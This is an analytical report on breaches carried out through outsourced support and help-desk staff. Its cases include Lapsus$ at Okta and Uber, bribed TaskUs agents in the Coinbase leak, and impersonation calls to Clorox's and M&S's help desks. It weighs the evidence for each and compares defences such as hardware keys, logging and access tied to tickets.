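On January 21, 2022, an intruder controlled the computer of a contract support engineer for 25 minutes while the engineer was logged in to Okta's systems. Okta runs a login service that other businesses use to check their employees' passwords and second factors, so misuse of its support tools could affect many companies at once. The engineer worked for Sykes, which the outsourcing firm Sitel had bought. Unlike Thompson, who had reached Capital One's data without anyone's login, this intruder relied on the contractor's. The businesses at risk were Okta's customers, who had no contract with Sitel.

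Two months later Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who stole companies' data and threatened to release it, posted the intruder's screenshots online. Okta's statements cover only this breach, from the client's side. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, compared attacks on many organisations in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023).

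### An alert in January, screenshots in March

Most of the dates come from a timeline Okta (2022) published about a day after the screenshots appeared. The intruder had been in Sitel's systems since January 16, according to investigators Sitel hired. At 23:18 UTC on January 20, Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the login prompt that followed, so the attempt failed. Okta suspended the account and ended its open sessions at 00:28 on January 21. Later that day it sent Sitel the technical traces it had found.

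Okta then waited for the report from Sitel's investigators, who worked until February 28 and dated it March 10. On March 17, Okta received only a summary. Lapsus$ posted the screenshots at 03:30 UTC on March 22, and within ninety minutes Okta had connected them with the January incident. Okta received the full report nine hours after the screenshots were posted.

The summary had not included the screenshots, which showed that the attacker had done more than try a password. The attacker had used Remote Desktop Protocol, a Windows feature for operating a computer remotely, to control the engineer's machine while it was logged in to Okta. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left open in a coffee shop. A second login factor had stopped the attempt on January 20, but it does not stop someone using a machine that has already passed that check.

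### What a support engineer could do

Support engineers did most of their work in SuperUser, an internal application for basic management of customers' Okta accounts. They also used Slack for chat, Jira for tracking tasks and Salesforce for support tickets. According to Okta, the engineers could not create or delete users, download customer databases or open the source code. The company said SuperUser was built with least privilege in mind.

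Its later account complicates that description. In April, Okta (2022) reported that the intruder had been "unable to successfully perform" any settings changes, password or second-factor resets, or impersonation of a customer. The wording suggests that the application offered at least some of these functions. A reset would have mattered most, because resetting the login of a customer's employee may let an intruder into that customer's systems. Okta did not explain whether its controls blocked the intruder or the intruder ran out of time. It also said it would further restrict what support engineers could view, which implies that they had been able to see more than they needed.

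### From 366 customers to two

Okta deliberately started with a maximum estimate of the damage. Its staff went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened between January 16 and 21. They found 366, about 2.5% of Okta's customers. Most of this access was presumably ordinary support work.

In April Okta lowered the count to two customers. A second forensic firm hired by Okta concluded that the intruder had controlled a single workstation for 25 consecutive minutes, opened two customers' accounts in SuperUser, and seen some information in Slack and Jira. Okta had an obvious interest in a small number and did not name the firm. But it gave the report to all the customers it had first counted, who also had logs of what Sitel had done in their accounts, so a false figure would have been risky. The short duration is also plausible.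 Okta did not publish the hour, but if the 25 minutes fell just before 00:28 UTC and the suspended account belonged to the same engineer, Okta's quick response probably cut the intruder off.

The two-month delay is harder to excuse. Sitel owned and managed the engineer's computer, so Okta could not examine it and depended on Sitel's investigators. Okta said it was "greatly disappointed" by how long they took and conceded that it should have moved faster once it had the summary, but it had the summary for only five of the roughly sixty days. Okta held the SuperUser logs all along, and in March its staff analysed them in about 24 hours. It could have done the same in January, although it seems to have believed then that it had stopped a failed login attempt.

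Okta dropped Sitel as a vendor and later settled a shareholder lawsuit. It also took over managing every outside device that accesses its support tools, so it would not have to wait for a vendor's report in another incident. Customers can now see in their own logs when support staff use a support tool on their accounts.

### Paid insiders, bought passwords and repeated prompts

Lapsus$ had 8 to 10 known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its public Telegram channel had tens of thousands of followers, and the group polled them on whom to attack next.

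It also used the channel to recruit. Microsoft (2022) reproduced part of an advertisement that began "We recruit employees/insider at the following!!!!" The group wanted people at telecoms companies, software firms and call centres. For a fee, a recruit would hand over a password and approve the login prompt, or install remote-control software such as AnyDesk on a work computer. Microsoft found cases in which the group had got in through recruited employees of the target or its suppliers, but did not say how many.

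Telecoms staff were useful to Lapsus$ because they could perform SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a different SIM card. This is a routine service for customers with new phones, but an attacker who holds the new card receives the login codes that other companies text to the customer. Lapsus$ offered staff at some telecoms companies as much as $20,000 a week to perform swaps, though an advertised price is poor evidence of what anyone earned. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard of phone-shop employees who did it for $500 to $1,000.

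Bribery was one of the group's several methods. According to Microsoft, the group also bought passwords and session tokens on criminal forums, used a password stealer called Redline, and searched public code for credentials left in it. With a stolen token, it could log in without a second factor, as in Rosa's case. With only a password, it could send repeated login prompts to the owner's phone, sometimes late at night, until the owner approved one, a technique known as MFA fatigue. The group also phoned help desks to ask for password resets, using a caller who sounded like a native English speaker and could answer questions such as a mother's maiden name. Microsoft noted that many companies outsource their help desks.

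Once inside, the hackers looked where staff share information for credentials that would give them more access. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists a spreadsheet of administrators' passwords and cloud keys stored in Slack. One security company estimated that 40 to 60% of Lapsus$'s intrusions exploited weaknesses in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts. Unlike in the Home Depot breach, researchers saw no use of previously unknown software flaws.

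### Uber, September 2022

The breach of a contractor's account at Uber, the ride-hailing company, followed several of these steps in order. Uber's *Security update* (2022) concludes that malware on the contractor's personal device had probably exposed the contractor's Uber password, and that the attacker had probably bought the password on a criminal market. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor rejected the first requests but eventually accepted one.

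The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and used them to gain higher permissions in Slack and Google's office software. Uber did not explain how. The Cyber Safety Review Board, citing an analysis by the security firm CyberArk, describes a privileged password written into a script on a badly configured shared folder. If that is right, the Uber breach resembles Target's, because the contractor's own permissions would have given the attacker little access.

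The attacker posted a message to the whole company and made some internal sites display a graphic image. Uber reported that the attacker had also downloaded internal messages and taken or viewed invoice data from a finance tool. Uber had found no sign that the attacker reached customers' data or the systems that run its apps, though its investigation was still under way. An intruder trying to stay hidden might have done more harm with the same permissions.

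Uber attributed the attack to Lapsus$ but gave no reason beyond the similar techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Uber says Lapsus$ gang is behind the recent breach* (2022). A British court case later supported the attribution.

The Sitel engineer did not accept the prompt in January, and the Uber contractor rejected several in September before approving one. An attacker who can send unlimited prompts needs only one approval, so telling staff to be careful is a weak defence unless the company also limits the prompts or changes how they work.

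### How the Board gathered its evidence

The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to testify. It contacted 12 organisations that hackers had attacked, chosen from those that had already made some public disclosure. Six took part, four declined and two did not respond. The Board also consulted 28 other bodies, including the FBI, the Dutch police and several security companies, and reviewed about 130 public sources. It kept the participating victims anonymous unless they agreed otherwise or the facts were already public.

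Researchers could not reliably separate Lapsus$ from overlapping groups, so the Board studied them together. Many of its findings therefore cover a wider set of hackers with similar methods. The Board chose not to attribute attacks conclusively to Lapsus$.

This is still better evidence than a single reconstruction, because an error that recurs at several unrelated companies is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one. But six volunteers are a small and probably favourable sample. A company that had repelled an attack or recovered well had less to lose by talking than one that expected lawsuits, and the Board acknowledged that worries about legal liability kept some victims silent. The Board also did not publish how many victims had each weakness.

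The review describes Okta's case without naming the company, though a footnote cites Okta's April statement. The Board calls it a "three-stage supply chain attack" that went from the outsourcing firm to the service provider and then towards the provider's customers, who it says were the real target. It offers no direct evidence of the hackers' intentions, but they opened two customers' accounts in 25 minutes, which is consistent with that claim.

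### What it found about outsourcing firms

The Board concluded that hackers favoured business process outsourcers, the firms that supply support agents, data entry and similar services, because one such firm may have access to many clients. An attacker could bypass a client's defences by going through the outsourcer's, which were sometimes weaker. Some of the clients the Board spoke to had never included these firms in their risk assessments, despite giving them sensitive access to their systems. Many clients also vetted and supervised outsourced staff differently from their own employees.

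The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that most contracts did not clearly set out who was responsible for preventing or responding to attacks. After an attack, some clients ended the relationship with the outsourcer and brought the work in-house. Those that stayed found it hard to verify that the outsourcer was meeting their standards and had few ways to hold it to account.

The Board also cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which only 34% of respondents believed that a supplier would tell them about a breach. Sitel only partly fits that pattern, because Okta raised the alarm and Sitel did investigate. The problem was that Okta could not see the evidence for itself. To address this, the Board suggests two measures for highly sensitive work: outsourced staff should use computers the client owns, and the client and outsourcer should write and rehearse a joint response plan. Okta had already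 adopted a version of the first.

The Board argues in part that the savings from outsourcing may not justify the risks. It did not compare the breach rates of outsourced and in-house teams, so its evidence cannot show that outsourced agents are worse at resisting attackers. In-house employees also approved attackers' login prompts and took bribes. The evidence better supports the criticism that clients gave outsourced staff access similar to that of employees, with less oversight.

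### What stopped some of the attacks

Failed attacks rarely become public, because a company that keeps an intruder out usually has nothing to disclose. The Board's interviews covered some failed attacks, so they provide rare evidence of which defences work.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations with several layers of defence either repelled the attacks or recovered quickly. It singled out second factors based on an app or a physical token, and fast detection of unusual account behaviour. Companies with a rehearsed response plan also did better, particularly if their responders could talk on a separate channel, because Lapsus$ tended to join its victims' crisis calls. Expensive security software on staff computers did not stop attackers from obtaining employees' logins by deception.

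The Board's own appendix qualifies the praise for apps. An app that only asks the user to tap "approve" is open to the method that worked at Uber. Number matching is safer because the user must type a number from the login screen into the app, and a user who has not started a login has no number to type. The most resilient option was a hardware-backed login under FIDO2, an industry standard. The device responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use, and the user has no code to read out to a caller. The FIDO Alliance, which promotes the standard, was among the bodies that briefed the Board, but the technical reason for FIDO2's advantage does not depend on the Alliance's claims.

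Lapsus$ got into the internal tools of an American telecoms company and tried to take over phone accounts linked to the FBI and the Defense Department, according to the hackers' own screenshots, which KrebsOnSecurity reported. The login hadn't kept the hackers out, but extra protections on those accounts stopped the takeover. The Board recommends a similar safeguard for sensitive actions in general. Even after logging in, an employee would have to use a strong second factor again before opening a sensitive record or performing a SIM swap.

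That approach would also have been relevant at Okta, where the intruder controlled a machine that was already logged in. It would do less against a bribed agent, who can touch the key whenever prompted. To address insider threats, the Board points to the example of banks, which combine strict identity checks with closer monitoring of staff.

The evidence for training is mixed. The Board describes an awareness campaign for almost 100,000 workers, who then reported more incidents and became much better at spotting simulated fraudulent emails. The Board's source is a 2020 document from Cisco, the network equipment maker, and hackers among those the Board studied broke into Cisco in 2022. One breach does not prove that the training was useless, but workers who do better on simulated emails may still be fooled by a determined attacker.

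Lapsus$ had compromised one account at Microsoft and was taking source code when it publicly announced the intrusion. Microsoft was already investigating the account, and the announcement prompted it to interrupt the theft. Lapsus$ still released about 37 gigabytes of code, according to press reports that the Board cites.

No success rate for any single defence can be calculated from these cases, because the Board does not say how many organisations repelled an attack, or how many of those that failed had the same protections. Companies that buy hardware keys also tend to monitor accounts closely and rehearse their responses, so it is difficult to know how much each measure helped.

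### The arrests and the later use of the name

The City of London Police announced seven arrests on March 24, 2022. Five days later Lapsus$ said it was "back from vacation" and posted more stolen material. The police charged two juveniles on April 1, and in September they arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire. Brazilian police arrested another suspected member in October. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had last seen Lapsus$ active in September 2022 and thought the arrests had probably caused the group's decline in activity. The timing supports that explanation, although the Board could not rule out that members had joined other groups or changed their name.

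In August 2023 a British court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member of Lapsus$ and had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail (Lanterman, 2023). Psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, which included the attack on Uber. The jury also convicted a 17-year-old tried with him. That December a judge ordered the older defendant detained indefinitely in a hospital and gave the younger one a community sentence.

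The Lapsus$ name came back in 2025, when hackers combined it with the names of two other groups and called themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. In November they posted screenshots from inside CrowdStrike, a large security company. CrowdStrike said that it had dismissed an employee for sharing pictures of his screen and that nobody had breached its systems. The hackers claimed they had agreed to pay him $25,000, but they are the only source for that figure.

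Recruitment of this kind extends well beyond Lapsus$. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a market in employees' access, which criminals use for fraud, account takeovers and tampering with shipments.

In July 2026 a group using the Lapsus$ name announced that it was disbanding and left a mocking letter for the intelligence services hunting it. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), a Russian news report, credits it with five years of attacks, including those on Microsoft and Uber. The report treats everyone who has used the name as one continuous group, which is doubtful given the arrests and the gap in activity that the FBI described. Different people now claim the name, so Lapsus$'s claim of responsibility for the 2026 breach of Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, is weak evidence that anyone from the 2022 group took part.

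## Bribed customer-support agents, as disclosures and complaints describe them

On May 11, 2025, Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, received an email from someone who claimed to have its customers' records and demanded money not to publish them. The sender had apparently bought the records from support agents outside the United States. The agents looked up the customers themselves and passed on what they saw, whereas at Okta an intruder had taken over a support engineer's computer.

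The public record consists mainly of Coinbase's filings, short statements from the outsourcing firm TaskUs, a customers' lawsuit against TaskUs, and press reports that often rely on unnamed sources. The parties disagree about when the theft began and how many agents took part, and each has money at stake in the answer.

### What Coinbase disclosed

In its report to the American securities regulator, Coinbase (2025) wrote that the attacker appeared to have paid "multiple contractors or employees working in support roles" to collect information from systems they used in their jobs. The agents could see names, addresses, phone numbers, account balances, transaction histories and images of passports and driving licences. They could see only the last four digits of Social Security numbers and only part of bank account numbers. They had no access to passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency,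 and could not move customers' money.

Josh Cooper-Duckett, who investigates cryptocurrency thefts for victims, described how thieves usually used customer data in *How Hackers Are Turning Tech Support Into a Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report (McMillan, 2025). A caller claimed to work for Coinbase and made the claim convincing by reciting the customer's balance, the last four digits of a bank account and sometimes recent transactions. The caller then persuaded the customer to move the money to a new wallet whose keys the thieves already knew.

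Coinbase told the Journal that recruiters had approached agents through social media and Telegram with offers of $2,500. The agents' computers typically blocked USB drives and could not leave the office, so the recruiters began by paying for pictures of the screen. They also asked agents to list the software on their machines, and learned that many used an ad-blocking browser extension. The hackers used a flaw in the extension to insert code that collected customer data in bulk.

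Coinbase's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) lists 69,461 people affected, a breach date of December 26, 2024, and a discovery date of May 11, 2025. But Coinbase had already told the regulator that its monitoring had caught agents opening records "without business need" in earlier months, and that it had fired them. It also confirmed to Bloomberg, whose report Insurance Journal (2025) carried, that it began noticing unusual activity in January. May 11 seems to be when Coinbase realised that these incidents were part of one campaign.

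The attackers demanded $20 million by email. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse retail customers the callers had tricked, and estimated that repairs and reimbursements would cost $180 million to $400 million. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million of expenses from the theft in that quarter, or about $4,400 for each affected customer.

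### What TaskUs admits

TaskUs, a Texas company, had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017. It is also one of the support vendors on OpenAI's list of sub-processors. TaskUs admits that two of its employees illegally accessed a client's information. It says it fired them early in 2025, told the client immediately, and believes a wider criminal campaign had recruited them along with staff at other vendors.

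In a Reuters report reprinted as Claims Journal's *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India* (2025), five former employees said that TaskUs had caught an agent at its centre in Indore, India, photographing her work screen with her own phone. Investigators suspected her and an accomplice of selling Coinbase customers' data. Three of the former employees and another person familiar with the matter said that Coinbase heard about it immediately. The other person said it happened in January.

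If that is right, TaskUs told its client much faster than Sitel's investigators had told Okta, and Coinbase was responsible for the four months that passed before the public announcement. Coinbase says that when it first caught the agents, it warned customers whose information they might have accessed. The customers suing TaskUs say they got no timely warning.

TaskUs also confirmed that it had stopped handling Coinbase's calls in Indore and laid off 226 people there. It maintains that only two of its staff stole data and that criminals targeted Coinbase's own employees too. *Headaches at Coinbase* (Smith, 2025) reports that in May Coinbase's security chief, Philip Martin, said all the compromised agents worked in India. In June, Coinbase conceded to the Journal that recruiters had reached some of its employees and staff at other outsourcing firms, which it declined to name. The two statements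 can both be true, but the June one means that nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 69,461 records came from TaskUs.

### What the customers' lawyers allege

The law firm Greenbaum Olbrantz sued TaskUs on behalf of Coinbase customers in May 2025 and filed a longer complaint in September. The allegations come from private lawyers seeking damages, and no court has tested them, though Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* attributes some of them to "prosecutors".

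The complaint alleges that the Indore agent began selling data in September 2024, three months before the date Coinbase gave. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports the complaint's allegations that she sometimes took 200 photographs a day, that buyers paid $200 for each, and that her phone held the data of more than 10,000 customers when TaskUs caught her. The complaint also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues and that some team leaders and operations managers joined in. *8 Shocking Claims from Coinbase Data Breach Lawsuit* (Sephton) quotes the lawyers' estimate that the scheme involved "dozens, if not hundreds" of TaskUs employees. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit".

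The earlier start date has some independent support. One plaintiff says he got a call in October 2024 from someone who claimed to work for Coinbase and knew about transactions he had made a few weeks earlier. Cooper-Duckett also began hearing from victims of the same scam that autumn. Both accounts are consistent with a leak in Indore, but also with one at another vendor or at Coinbase itself.

The lawyers base their claim about the ring's size partly on the layoffs. Citing a former employee, they say TaskUs dismissed everyone because it could not identify all the participants. A simpler explanation is that the centre lost its Coinbase work and no longer needed the staff. The layoffs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

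On February 10, TaskUs dismissed the human resources team that was investigating the breach, and the allegation of concealment rests on this dismissal. It would be suspicious if the team still had work to do, but the published accounts do not establish that it did. TaskUs says it reported the theft in January and handed over its evidence. If so, it could probably have hidden little from Coinbase except the extent of the scheme, though it could still have kept the matter from the public. Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy* reports that the lawyers have a cooperating whistleblower, whose testimony could help establish whether TaskUs concealed the breach.

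### Who was behind it, and the arrests since

A person calling himself "puffy party" told Fortune that he was one of the hackers and that they were part of the Comm, a loose network of English-speaking teenagers and people in their twenties. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that he supplied screenshots of the extortion emails and of a former Coinbase executive's account, and that Coinbase did not dispute them. He said that one team bribed the agents and gathered the data, and that other groups called the customers in return for a share of the proceeds. Two security researchers found him credible. The screenshots suggest that he had access to the stolen material, but not that his account of each person's role is accurate.

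Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced on December 26, 2025 that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former Coinbase support agent. The Week (2025) quotes his post, which ends "Another one down and more still to come." Coinbase reportedly confirmed that the arrest was connected to the bribery. Armstrong did not name the agent's employer in the post, and police in Hyderabad, not Indore, made the arrest, so the case may involve another vendor.

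American prosecutors have also charged people accused of calling or messaging the customers. The Brooklyn District Attorney charged a man over a long-running scheme to impersonate Coinbase. On December 3, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against a 21-year-old from the Bronx accused of taking more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase customers. *Fake Coinbase Security Alerts* (Stone, 2026) describes fake emails, texts and automated calls warning that an account was compromised. Messages like these can work without stolen records, so the Manhattan case is not evidence of another bribed agent.

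### What a bribe is worth

The complaint puts the pay of an entry-level TaskUs employee in India at roughly $4,000 to $6,000 a year. At the alleged $200 per photograph, an employee could make that much from 20 to 30 photographs. A source told Weiss and Roberts that the agents earned more, $500 to $700 a month, in which case matching a year's pay would take 30 to 42 photographs. The $2,500 offers that Coinbase described equal five to seven and a half months' pay on the complaint's figures.

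The buyers could easily afford these prices. Cooper-Duckett's clients had typically lost more than $1 million each, enough to pay for 5,000 photographs. People who hire an investigator have probably lost more than most victims, but even a $20,000 theft would pay for 100 photographs.

An agent who gets caught may also have little to lose. Martin told the Journal that people in some countries face few legal consequences for this kind of theft and that a dismissed agent can easily find similar work. At the wages given in the complaint, an agent would lose at most $1,000 in two months without a job, the price of five photographs. The Hyderabad arrest suggests that there is some legal risk, and more arrests would increase it.

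However, the complaint's figures are hard to reconcile. It estimates total bribes of at least $500,000. At $200 each, that amount would buy 2,500 photographs, which an agent taking 200 a day could produce in 13 days. If buyers had paid for a separate photograph of each of the 10,000 customers whose data was on her phone, she alone would have earned $2 million. Perhaps the buyers paid for only some of the pictures, or $200 was the highest price rather than the usual one. The payment for 20 to 30 photographs at that price illustrates how large the temptation could be, but it is poor evidence of what anyone earned.

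Low pay also explains little of the behaviour, because most agents on the same wages apparently sold nothing. TaskUs says two people stole data, which would be fewer than 1% of those who lost their jobs in Indore. If "dozens" did, most of the staff were still uninvolved, and selling data would have been normal at that centre only if "hundreds" did. Nobody has published how many agents received an offer, so the number who refused is unknown. A recruiter at the next desk or a supervisor who has already taken money may influence an agent as much as the wage does.

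Higher wages alone would probably not solve the problem. The complaint says that comparable American support staff earn about $43,000 a year, which the agent could allegedly make by selling 215 photographs, or about one day's work at the alleged peak. Coinbase is opening a support centre in the United States. American police and courts can reach staff there more easily, which is a stronger reason than higher pay to expect the centre to help.

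### Shopify in 2020, and offers that other exchanges caught

Bribery of support agents predates the cases at cryptocurrency exchanges. In September 2020 Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, announced that two members of its support team had tried to obtain customers' transaction records from fewer than 200 merchants, according to a ZDNet report cited in *Shopify discloses security incident caused by two rogue employees* (Winant, 2020). Although the headline uses the word "employees", the two worked for a contractor, according to the later US indictment. Digital Guardian reports that one was in Portugal and the other in the Philippines, and that both were allowed to use Shopify's network only for customer service.

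The indictment accuses a Californian of paying the agent in the Philippines to take screenshots or upload data to Google Drive. He allegedly wanted to win business from the merchants whose data he bought. The payment included thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency and, according to a TechCrunch report carried by DP Tribune, fake positive reviews from merchants the agent had served. Good reviews presumably helped the agent's standing at work.

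Some of the stolen Shopify data may have belonged to customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The *Forsberg v Shopify complaint* (2022) alleges that hackers obtained a list of Ledger's customers through Shopify and its contractor, which it identifies as TaskUs. If so, the same vendor was involved in both cases, but this too is an allegation by plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2020, the grocery delivery company Instacart disclosed that two employees of a support vendor might have viewed more profiles of its workers than they needed to, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Recent Insider Attacks Stress the Importance of Smart Business Practices*.

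Two of Coinbase's competitors, Binance and Kraken, reportedly received similar approaches and lost no customer data, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *Binance, Kraken Are Said to Have Been Targets of Hacks* (2025). The report cites unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment. Scammers sent Binance support agents an offer and a Telegram address for replies. Binance uses AI software to look for such offers in several languages. DL News says the software monitors chats between support staff and customers, and credits both exchanges with stricter internal controls.

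Software of this kind can detect an offer made in the company's own chat, but not one sent to an agent's personal phone, which is how some recruiters reached Coinbase's agents. The claim that Binance and Kraken lost nothing is hard to check, because an agent who accepted an offer and photographed a few screens might have gone unnoticed.

### What limits the damage when the login is genuine

A bribed agent passes every login check. Blocking USB drives and uploads does not help much either, because she can photograph the screen with her phone, and neither the vendor's computer nor the client's server records the photo.

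An agent has to open a customer's record before she can photograph it, and the client's software can log that. Coinbase evidently caught some agents this way. TaskUs reportedly caught the Indore agent because she had a phone at her desk. The complaint says that TaskUs banned phones there but seldom enforced its rules, and that it had no software to record what agents typed. The criticism about enforcement is more serious, because a client that logs every record opened has little need to log keystrokes.

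A log is most useful when the client can compare it with the agent's assigned work. Suppose Rosa, the support agent at Fenwick's vendor, handles 40 tickets a shift. If she can search for any customer, she can photograph 200 records a shift and pick the ones a buyer wants, such as those of the richest customers. If Fenwick's system opens a record only when she has a ticket for it, she can take at most 40, and neither she nor the buyer can choose which. She could still sell 800 records over 20 shifts, and her viewing history would look normal. Tying access to tickets makes bribery less profitable but not easy to detect, and it fails if the buyer can open false tickets in customers' names.

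A cap would also limit malicious code like that in the agents' browsers, if Fenwick's server enforces it. The code might work faster than Rosa, but it could collect only records that her account could open. Allowing only approved browser extensions would close this route altogether.

Hiding part of a customer's record limits what a bribed agent can photograph and sell. Coinbase's agents could not sell full Social Security numbers because they never saw them. But they could see the last four digits, the balance and the recent transactions, which were enough to make a caller convincing. Agents could handle many tickets without seeing those details. For example, a customer could state the amount of her last deposit, and the software could show the agent only whether it was correct. An agent investigating a missing transfer would still need the transaction history, so the client would have to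 allow exceptions and check how often staff used them.

The client can also make stolen records less useful to the thieves. Coinbase's letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, says flagged accounts now require extra identity checks for large withdrawals and show scam warnings. These measures can work even after an agent has sold the data, although a customer who trusts a scam caller may click through a warning. Coinbase has not said how many thefts the measures prevented.

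A client that catches one bribed agent also has reason to review what its other agents have been viewing, including those at other vendors, because recruiters who approach one agent have probably approached others. Coinbase connected its cases only after it received the extortion email.

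## Deceived IT help desks, as call transcripts and police cases show them

The support agents who sold Coinbase's records could look up customers but could not log in as anyone else. An IT help desk agent can reset an employee's password and second login factor, so an impostor who persuades the agent can log in as that employee. The agent may never suspect anything, because restoring access is a routine part of the job.

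Every company needs a way to restore account access, because people forget passwords and lose phones. That limits how much a more secure login can achieve. A hardware key defeats a fake login page, but it does not help if an attacker persuades the help desk to replace a supposedly lost key with a new one. Help desk agents usually cannot see the caller, so they rely on a few facts that only the employee should know.

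### The calls to Clorox's help desk

In 2013, the American bleach maker Clorox hired the IT services company Cognizant to run its employees' help desk, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. On August 11, 2023, someone phoned the desk, claimed to be a Clorox employee, and asked for a new password and a reset of the second login factor. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, and its complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls.

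In one call transcript, quoted by Reuters in a report carried by Carrier Management, the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offers to provide one. Clorox says the agents complied without verifying the caller through, for example, an employee number or a manager's name. A news report reposted by CISO2CISO describes repeat calls the same day involving several accounts.

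According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox says it had given Cognizant a simple procedure that involved a self-service password reset tool, a check of the manager's name, and confirmation emails. Clorox had changed the procedure in January 2023, and the two companies met every week, according to CPO Magazine. In February a Clorox manager raised the update with Cognizant. After some reminders, the head of Cognizant's desk replied that it was done and wrote "Educated the team". In its complaint, Clorox calls this a "blatant lie", as quoted in a report that CISO2CISO reposted.

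With the new logins, the intruder changed the phone numbers that received login codes, disabled security tools and copied sensitive files. Clorox shut down systems, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand for weeks. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, of which about $50 million was for the clean-up and the rest for products it could not ship. It also accuses Cognizant of hampering the recovery by failing to deactivate certain accounts and restore data properly.

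Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own security system "inept" (Croft, 2025, *Cognizant calls Clorox’s cyber team ‘inept’, accuses it of shifting blame*).

Cognizant does not dispute the transcripts in that reply. Clorox's lawyers chose the extracts, but Cognizant could presumably rebut misleading ones with the full recordings, so the extracts are stronger evidence than most of a complaint. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts, but that if the caller really only had to ask, the agents' conduct was negligence.

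Cognizant has a better case on the size of the damage. How far an intruder could get with several employees' accounts depended on whose accounts they were and how well Clorox had divided its network. Clorox controlled both, as Target had. The required checks also might not have kept this caller out. Managers' names are often on networking sites, so a caller who expected to be asked for one could have looked it up. The confirmation emails might have been more useful, as long as they reached someone other than the caller.

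### Scattered Spider, and the casinos in 2023

Reporters linked the Clorox attack to Scattered Spider, although SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed the link. Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking hackers, most in their teens or early twenties, who steal data and demand ransoms. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that they often pose as employees or contractors to deceive help desks.

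The fullest official account of their methods is FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with five agencies from Canada, Australia and Britain and updated in July 2025. The group began with mass phishing, using web addresses that combined a company's name with a word such as "helpdesk". It also phoned employees, posing as IT staff. The 2025 update also describes hackers phoning the help desk as if they were employees. They tend to call several times, first to learn what the desk requires for a reset and then to collect it. Social media and leaked databases supply many of the personal details.

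Once inside, the hackers register their own second factor and install ordinary remote-control software, which security tools may not flag. Like Lapsus$, they look for stored passwords and join the victim's crisis calls. They also read the company's Slack, Teams and email to see whether anyone has noticed them. They take data for extortion and sometimes encrypt the victim's servers, most recently with DragonForce ransomware.

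The agencies describe the group's targets as large companies "and their contracted information technology (IT) help desks". The agencies drew on FBI investigations up to June 2025, press reports and unnamed "trusted third parties". They do not say how many of the deceived desks belonged to contractors.

Attributing attacks to a group is also partly circular. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told Parliament that attackers never send a letter signed "Scattered Spider" and that security advisers recognise them by their pattern of attack. If investigators treat a help-desk call as one sign of Scattered Spider, the group will appear to specialise in such calls even if other hackers make many of them.

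In September 2023, weeks after the Clorox calls, attacks disrupted the Las Vegas casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. The MGM attack cost an estimated $100 million (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). The security firm Huntress, quoted by The Stack, suggests that both attacks involved calling a help desk to reset credentials. Caesars told the US securities regulator at the time that the intruders had used social engineering on an outsourced IT support vendor. Public accounts do not make clear who employed the help desk agents at MGM.

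### Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, April 2025

Executives of two British retailers described attacks on their companies to a parliamentary committee on the same day in July 2025. They left out much because police were still investigating and no opponent was cross-examining them. But they gave dates and admitted weaknesses, which companies rarely do in public.

Intruders entered M&S's systems on April 17 through what Norman called "sophisticated impersonation". He said they had "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply asking for a password change, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The point of entry involved a third party, but Norman did not name it or explain its role. M&S noticed the intruders on April 19, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and told the public on April 22. The intruders first contacted M&S directly about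 a week after they got in.

M&S shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack. Norman conceded that the company's mix of old and new systems was hard to divide into compartments. He declined to say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

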